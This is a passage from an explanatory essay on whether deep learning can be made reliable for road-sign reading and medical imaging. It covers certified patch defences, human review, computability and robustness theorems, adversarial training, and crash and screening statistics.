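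Suppose the network reads a clean sign correctly under every mask and every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all, and an attacker then adds a patch. When a mask covers the whole patch, the network receives only clean pixels, so it gives the correct answer whichever second mask the defence adds. A mask that leaves the patch visible may produce a wrong answer, but adding the mask that covers the patch corrects it. When the masks disagree, the defence accepts a minority answer only if it stays the same under every second mask, so it accepts a correct minority answer and rejects a wrong one.

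A mask that hides a patch can also hide the digits on a speed-limit sign. With ordinary training, one small network had an error rate of 50% to 59% under each of the four central masks, and the defence could certify none of the 651 speed-limit signs. The researchers therefore trained the networks on masked signs. The table gives the results for the larger network, ResNet-50, on 2,000 test images.

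| | Ordinary training, no defence | Ordinary training, with defence | Masked training, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean signs | 99.2% | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Correct on signs with a computed patch | 76.6% | 74.6% | 85.7% |
| Certified against every patch of this size | – | 4.8% | 60.0% |

The defence raises the error rate on clean signs from 0.8% to 6.3%. On these figures, it would reduce total errors only if more than about 38% of signs carried such a patch. This calculation somewhat understates the defence's benefit, because the test placed patches at random, while a determined attacker would choose the most effective place. But almost all real signs have no adversarial patch, so a carmaker using the defence would accept many more errors on clean signs to prevent a few caused by patches.

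The guarantee is also narrower than "60% certified" may sound, because certifying a sign requires a clean image and the correct label, and a car has neither. The car gets an answer but cannot tell whether the sign is one of the 60%. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) studies a different kind of defence that warns of a suspected patch, which is closer to what a driver needs. It also uses patches covering about 2% of the image in its main road-sign comparison.

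Other recent work assumes similar patch sizes. *CertMask* (2025) considers patches covering 1% to 3% of ImageNet photos. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the certified accuracy of some defences falls to zero when the patch covers nearly a fifth of the image. Several physical attacks are about that large, including Etim and Szefer's most effective black sticker, which covered about a fifth of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues used several stickers, which a guarantee for one patch doesn't cover. McAfee's two-inch strip of tape would probably fit within the limit.

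The defence is also slow, because it runs the network at least 36 times for every image and sometimes as many as 666. At 30 images per second, that is about 1,100 to 20,000 runs per second for one sign. The tests used digital patches on cropped signs, so they did not include the detector that has to find the sign in the street.

### What a human reviewer adds

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. It undermines the assumption that a person will catch what the software misses. Granstedt and colleagues cite research showing that AI errors can mislead human judgement and that doctors can take on a model's biases. They argue that a device with fewer errors could still be worse for patients if its errors are more plausible.

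A device that makes fewer errors can still let more of them affect patients if the errors are harder to spot. Suppose an older device makes ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and doctors catch nine. A new device makes only four in the same number of scans, but they look so natural that doctors catch one. The number of errors that affect patients rises from one to three.

Plausible images can fool experts even without automation bias. Huang and colleagues asked three pathologists to rate 127 virtually stained kidney images. The pathologists gave acceptable scores to some images from the poor networks, including some with missing cell nuclei. They were rating the quality of the staining and had no chemically stained image for comparison, so they could hardly have known that a nucleus was missing from a picture that looked normal.

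A driver also needs a warning early enough to react, a concern NHTSA has raised about Tesla's degradation detection. But a warning can cause harm if it reaches people before anyone has checked it, as happened at a school near Baltimore in October 2025.

Software from the company Omnilert monitors more than 7,000 cameras in Baltimore County's schools for guns. On the evening of 20 October, it raised an alert at Kenwood High School because of a student's bag of crisps. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student's Bag of Chips for Gun* reproduces a statement from the school district and the county police, with this timeline:

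| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | The software sends an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Reviewers examine the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives |

The student told The Baltimore Banner that several officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found only the crisp packet. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colours on the packet and the way he was holding it, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*. No one had tampered with the packet or the camera, so this was an ordinary recognition error.

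Two school safety officials and a school safety specialist from the county police correctly rejected the alert within about two minutes. But the district also sends alerts and cancellations to other staff for their information. A district spokesperson acknowledged that the principal did not know about the cancellation when she contacted the officer. It is unclear from the accounts whether she never received the message or overlooked it.

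The information then became less accurate as people passed it on. Reviewers had rejected a computer's guess about an object, but police, quoted by ABC 17 News, said they responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon". Officers who hear that have much less reason for doubt than someone looking at the original picture. A police employee had helped cancel the alert 11 minutes before the principal's call, but the timeline doesn't show anyone checking with that employee before officers arrived.

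Automation bias is too simple an explanation here, because a principal who receives a gun alert and no cancellation has good reason to call for help. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, told The Baltimore Banner that really bad events have "multiple failure points". In this case, the recognition error caused harm only because the correction did not reach everyone who had received the alert.

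The district plans to add reminders to its annual safety training and wants administrators with concerns to contact its safety or school directors. The police will remind school officers of the procedure for evenings. These steps, from the joint statement, rely on people remembering a rule during an emergency. The statement doesn't include either of two possible software changes. The software could send each alert only to the reviewers until they decide, which would have taken two minutes in this case. Two minutes could matter a great deal with a real gun, so another option is to alert everyone at once and make each recipient confirm any cancellation.

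## Whether these failures show limits that better models cannot remove

No safeguard catches every kind of error, which may suggest that deep learning has limits no better model can remove. Four arguments support this view, based on missing information, the limits of computation, a conflict between accuracy and robustness, and the failures themselves. They differ a lot in how much they prove.

### Information that the sensor never recorded

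In the two-pixel example, the healthy patient and the patient with a lesion produce the same measurement, so any software that outputs one image per scan, however good, must be wrong about one of them. Similarly, if a camera records a white lorry and a bright sky as the same number, a car's software cannot use that number to distinguish them.

This argument is valid, but it is not really about deep learning, because a radiologist or any future program would be in the same position. It also rules out only certainty. Priors are often right, so a method can be very accurate without being certain. For a measurement $y$, the best accuracy that any method can reach is the probability of the likeliest image:

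$$\max_x P(x \mid y)$$

Suppose the two-pixel scanner reads 10 for 100 patients, of whom 99 are (5, 5) and one, the patient with the lesion, is (9, 1). Better training may raise a network's score from 90 correct to 99, but no training will raise it to 100, because the network can't tell the patients apart from the same reading. At 99, the patient it gets wrong is always the one with the lesion.

The limit applies to what a model can do with a given measurement, but people can partly choose how much information is missing. A product's designers decide what to measure, and they can add a different kind of sensor to a car. A hospital can take more readings, and a car can slow down to give its cameras more time before it reaches whatever is ahead.

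Gottschling and colleagues, whose theorems on hallucination develop this argument, ask whether people should give up on deep learning for such problems and answer "Of course not". They point to a large body of theory showing that neural networks can in principle represent very good reconstruction methods.

### Networks that exist but that no algorithm can find

That reply assumes that somebody can find the good network. Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, proved that this is sometimes impossible. Their result supports an argument with three premises:

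1. For many problems, a network exists that is both accurate and stable.
2. Such a network is of use only if an algorithm can find it from data.
3. For some of these problems, no algorithm can.

If all three are true, better training will never make systems as reliable on some problems as seems mathematically possible. Colbrook and colleagues connect this to the 18th problem on the mathematician Steve Smale's list of open problems for the 21st century, which asks about the limits of artificial and human intelligence.

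The theorem is about a calculation that conventional reconstruction software often uses. Given a matrix $A$ that describes the scanner and a measurement $y$, the software looks for the $x$ that minimises

$$\lambda \|x\|_1 + \|Ax - y\|_2$$

The first term adds up the sizes of all the entries in $x$, which favours answers with few non-zero entries. The second penalises disagreement with the measurement. The theorem also covers two close variants. In all three problems, the training algorithm can read $A$ and $y$ to any finite number of digits but not exactly, because a computer cannot store a number such as $\sqrt{2}$ exactly.

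Now choose any whole number $K$ of at least 3. Colbrook and colleagues prove that there is a class of these problems, all well behaved by the usual numerical measures, for which the following hold together:

- No algorithm can produce a network with an error of at most $10^{-K}$ on the whole class, and no randomised algorithm can do so with a probability above 50%.
- An algorithm can achieve $10^{-(K-1)}$, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need.
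- An algorithm can achieve $10^{-(K-2)}$ with a fixed number of training examples, which can be as low as one.

With $K = 3$, an error of 0.001 is out of reach, 0.01 may take any amount of data, and 0.1 is easy.

A simplified example shows how a network can exist and still be impossible to find. Two pixels must satisfy $x_1 + a x_2 = 0.01$, and the goal is the solution with the smallest $|x_1| + |x_2|$. If $a$ is slightly below 1, the solution is (0.01, 0), and if $a$ is slightly above 1, it is very close to (0, 0.01). A trivial network can output either one. But if $a$ agrees with 1 to 50 digits, an algorithm that has read 50 digits cannot determine which network is correct, and reading 50 more may not settle it. The algorithm has to stop at some point, and the safest output is then (0.005, 0.005), which is wrong by 0.005 in each pixel. It can guarantee an error below 0.01 but not below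 0.001.

Colbrook's slides *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks* report a test on a problem with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. With 8,000 training samples, one kind of network had an error of 0.3 for $K = 1$, 0.003 for $K = 3$ and 0.000003 for $K = 6$. Each error is between $10^{-K}$ and $10^{-K+1}$, as the theorem predicts. More precise input data did not reduce the errors.

### How far the theorem reaches

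The main objection to the theorem is that the mathematicians constructed its classes of problems to be hard, and nobody has shown that MRI scans of real patients form such a class. An error in the sixth digit would also be invisible in a picture. But the test with $K = 1$ had an error of 0.3, so the barrier can also occur with errors large enough to matter.

The theorem's limit comes from the problems themselves, so it applies to conventional software too. If a conventional program could solve these problems to $K$ digits, an algorithm could use its answers to build the network that the theorem rules out.

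The same paper contains positive results. Its preprint, *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, describes an algorithm that builds stable networks called FIRENETs under two conditions. The image must have few important components when the software breaks it down into wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes. The measurements must also distinguish clearly between any two images of this kind. If $\phi_n$ is a FIRENET whose number of layers grows in proportion to $n$, its error satisfies

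$$\|\phi_n(y) - x\| \lesssim \delta + e^{-n}$$

where $\delta$ covers the noise and how far the image departs from the wavelet assumption, and the sign $\lesssim$ allows for a constant factor. Adding layers makes the second term shrink very quickly, after which the error is roughly proportional to the noise. For MRI, a suitable random choice of readings meets the condition on the measurements with high probability.

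Colbrook and colleagues then searched for tiny changes that would ruin the output of a FIRENET, as Antun and colleagues had done with AUTOMAP. They tuned the search much more than AUTOMAP had required, but the FIRENET's error never grew much beyond the size of the change. When they fed AUTOMAP's ruined image into a FIRENET as a starting point, the FIRENET repaired it.

A FIRENET gets its stability by following the steps of an older optimisation method, so its guarantee depends on the same assumption about images. Colbrook and colleagues also show that a network without such a guarantee can lose accuracy when it is made stable. They trained an ordinary network on noisy measurements of ellipses, and it withstood worst-case changes but almost entirely erased a small detail that had not been in its training images. They describe the best balance between stability and accuracy as largely an open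 problem.

*The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves a similar result for classifiers. For many simple classification problems, training ReLU networks with a fixed architecture produces networks that are either inaccurate or unstable, even though accurate, stable networks exist. *Stabilizing Deep Tomographic Reconstruction* (2020) fairly summarizes the work on medical images, saying that deep networks for reconstruction "can and cannot be computed under different conditions".

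The computability theorem refutes the common assumption that if a good network exists, it can eventually be found with enough data and computing power. Researchers have to establish for each kind of problem whether such a network can be found.

### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

Another argument is that a classifier, such as a sign reader, cannot be both as accurate as possible and robust. To be as accurate as possible, it has to use every feature that helps, including the fragile ones that Ilyas and colleagues described, and an attacker can alter those to cause errors.

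Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved this for an artificial data set in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018). Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one sturdy feature that matches the label 95% of the time, and a large number $d$ of fragile features. Each fragile feature is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, shifted by a very small amount $\eta$ in the direction of the label.

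With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, one fragile feature predicts the label correctly about 51% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 does so 99.9% of the time. An attacker who moves every fragile feature by 0.06 toward the wrong label cuts the accuracy of a classifier that relies on the average to 0.1%. The sturdy feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 hardly affects it. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

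No classifier can have the best of both. If it is right at least $1-\delta$ of the time on ordinary examples, and the sturdy feature matches the label with probability $p$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, a classifier that is 99% accurate can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%. The sturdy feature is wrong, and conflicts with the fragile features, in 5% of examples. Because the classifier errs on only 1% of all examples, it can get at most a fifth of that 5% wrong, so it has to follow the fragile features in at least four out of five conflicts. The attacker creates the same kind of conflict in the other 95% of examples, and the classifier again follows the fragile features at least four times out of five. It is therefore right in at most a fifth of that 95%, or 19%.

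Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, dispute that real images are like this. They prove that if the categories are far enough apart, a classifier that gives each image the label of the nearest category is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. For example, if every stop sign image differs from every speed limit image by at least 0.2 in some pixel, changing each pixel by less than 0.1 always leaves an image closest to its own category. Yang and colleagues report that the categories in standard image collections are far enough apart for the usual attack sizes.

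Both theorems are correct, but they make different assumptions. In the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, the categories overlap because noise occasionally makes a +1 example look just like a −1 example. Photos of cats and lorries rarely overlap, so the assumption of Yang and colleagues describes most image collections better. But constructing their classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each category, and a training set contains only a sample, so proving that a good classifier exists is easier than finding it, as in the work of Colbrook and colleagues.

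### What adversarial training has achieved

The usual way to look for a robust classifier is adversarial training. Ordinary training lowers the loss $L$ on the training images. Adversarial training lowers it on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

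Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. For each batch of images, the computer searches for the small change $\delta$ that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. It repeats the search throughout training because a change that fooled the network earlier may no longer work. With the usual ten-step search, each round takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training round.

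Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training sometimes raises accuracy on unaltered images when training examples are scarce, especially for handwritten digits. With more examples the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks became less accurate than ordinary ones.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, investigated whether the method just needs more computing power. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million computer-generated images in the style of CIFAR-10, and fitted the results to the formula

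$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow. The last, $E$, does not, though it depends on how realistic the generated images are.

Their best network, trained on 300 million images, classified 74% of test images correctly when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range. The formula predicts that this accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the powerful chips available at the time.

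After examining the altered images, the researchers attributed the 90% ceiling to the images rather than to a permanent flaw in the networks. People in a small study also scored around 90%, because about one in ten altered images no longer looked like its original category. A network that labels an altered horse image as something else may therefore be right, and the test cannot distinguish a perfect classifier from one that only matches a person. The gap between 74% and 90% is still real, and making the same kind of network bigger is an impractical way to close it.

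*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the results of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, a public ranking. The table compares the most robust network for each image collection with the best ordinary network.

| Image collection | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Same network on unaltered images | Best ordinary network on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
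| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |

These are the best figures in the ranking as of July 2026, but its newest network dates from 2024, so higher results may exist elsewhere. The last column also overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the best ordinary networks often have different designs from the robust ones. When Bunzel compared networks with the same or a similar design, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the collection and the type of attack. In two cases the robust network was more accurate by about 0.4 points. Such small margins could come from imperfect matching, but they are consistent with the view that the conflict between robustness and accuracy comes from current methods and is not unavoidable.

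Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, suggest why progress is slow. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. They repeated this many times to estimate how many independent directions an image can vary in while the network still classifies it as a cat with high confidence. The estimate was about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary network, compared with between 10 and 20 for real photos of cats.

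If a network labels images "cat" in nearly every direction, every photo of a dog has a "cat" image close by, and an attacker only has to find it. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust, but even the most robust had far more than the figure for real photos. This comparison slightly overstates the networks' error, because people also recognise cats in drawings and under faint noise. The correlation also doesn't prove that having more of these directions makes a network less robust.

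The argument from conflict is therefore weaker than the one from missing information. After more than a decade, no known method makes a classifier both highly accurate and highly robust, even on tiny photos, but nobody has proved that this is impossible for real images. The robustness tests also allow only faint changes to each pixel, so a good score would not guarantee protection against stickers.

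### From a demonstrated failure to an unsafe product

The most common argument outside research papers is that a product on sale is unsafe because it uses the same technology as a deep learning system that made a dangerous mistake in a demonstration.

An attack that works in a demonstration may not work on a product. Wang and colleagues found that 28 of 30 combinations of attack, model and sign never worked on production cars. Calling a system unsafe also requires a failure rate and something to compare it with, because human drivers and radiologists make dangerous mistakes too.

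Waymo has published the largest comparison of driverless cars with human drivers, covering about 271 million miles driven in five areas with no human driver through June 2026. Its cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or 55 fewer, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag deployed. These figures imply about three serious crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, a difference far too large to be chance.

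Waymo produced these figures itself, including the estimate of how human drivers would have done. That estimate is based on crash rates for surface streets, so it doesn't cover motorways. According to Waymo, the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted an earlier analysis of 56.7 million miles, which found 92% fewer crashes with injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. The figures are also weak evidence about other manufacturers' cars. Waymo's cars carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and a system that relies on cameras alone may do much worse in glare.

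For medicine, the best comparison is a Swedish randomised trial of breast screening with about 106,000 women, which Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Random assignment makes the trial much stronger evidence than a company's comparison with an estimate. But the trial tested software that helps read mammograms, not software that reconstructs images from incomplete data, so it does not show how often accelerated MRI produces false lesions.

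### Why a good average can hide a severe failure

A system can be much safer than people on average yet much more dangerous than they are in one situation. The invented figures below are for a driverless car that does very well in ordinary conditions and badly in a rare one, such as dense dust.

| Conditions | Share of miles | Human crashes per million miles | Driverless crashes per million miles |
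|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Rare | 0.1% | 1 | 20 |
| All | 100% | 0.20 | 0.03 |

Overall, this car has 85% fewer crashes than a human driver. In the rare conditions it has 20 times as many as a human driver, and two thirds of its crashes happen there. A regulator who looked only at the average would miss this serious fault, but rejecting the car based only on its crashes in dust would keep a car that is much safer overall off the road.

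Waymo's cars can have a very low rate of serious crashes and still be recalled for driving past ramp closures into construction zones, which few human drivers would do. A similar fault could go unnoticed in the screening trial. If the AI made radiologists miss every case of a cancer type that accounts for 1% of all cancers, the detection rate would change by at most one percentage point, so researchers would have to look for such a fault separately.

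### What a clean test can establish

The $3/n$ rule, which limits what small MRI studies can show, applies to any product. After $n$ independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$, so 3,000 scans without a false structure are still consistent with a failure rate of about one in 1,000. A set of 3,000 images from 30 patients does not count as 3,000 trials, because images from the same patient are not independent.

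Serious car crashes are so rare that the rule requires millions of miles of driving. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers have one about every 4.7 million miles, so a new system would have to drive about 14 million miles without one to show that it is better than average. Waymo's June 2026 update covers more than 5.4 million miles in Atlanta, over which an average driver would have had roughly 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. An average driver would have about a 30% chance of having no such crashes over that distance, so a clean record would prove very little. Less severe crashes are more common, which is why Waymo could already report a statistically significant reduction in those.

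The rule does not cover attackers, because random testing draws inputs as they normally occur, while an attacker chooses them. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, the system will pass any realistic random test, but someone who finds that input can use it every time. The classifier in Tsipras and colleagues' example is right 99.9% of the time in random tests and 0.1% of the time under attack. Testing with known attacks helps, but as Salvatore and colleagues note, the result is only an upper limit on robustness, because someone may invent a stronger attack.

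A test without failures is also evidence only about the conditions and software version tested. A new scanner, a first winter in a new city or a software update can change the failure rate, which makes the earlier trials weaker evidence.

### What regulators ask for

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their working life. In its 2021 outline, which Colbrook quotes in his slides, the European Commission had promised a "high level". The Act requires developers to make these systems resilient to errors and faults and, where relevant, to protect them against adversarial examples, but it sets no maximum failure rate.

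These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act originally set August 2027 as their start date, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that could last until August 2028. Cars fall mainly under separate vehicle-approval rules.

The US FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report how performance varies between patient groups and how uncertain their estimates are, and plan for changes in performance after the product goes on sale. It also covers attacks such as inputs designed to make a model err. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and the draft sets no general limit on how often a reconstruction may add or remove a lesion.
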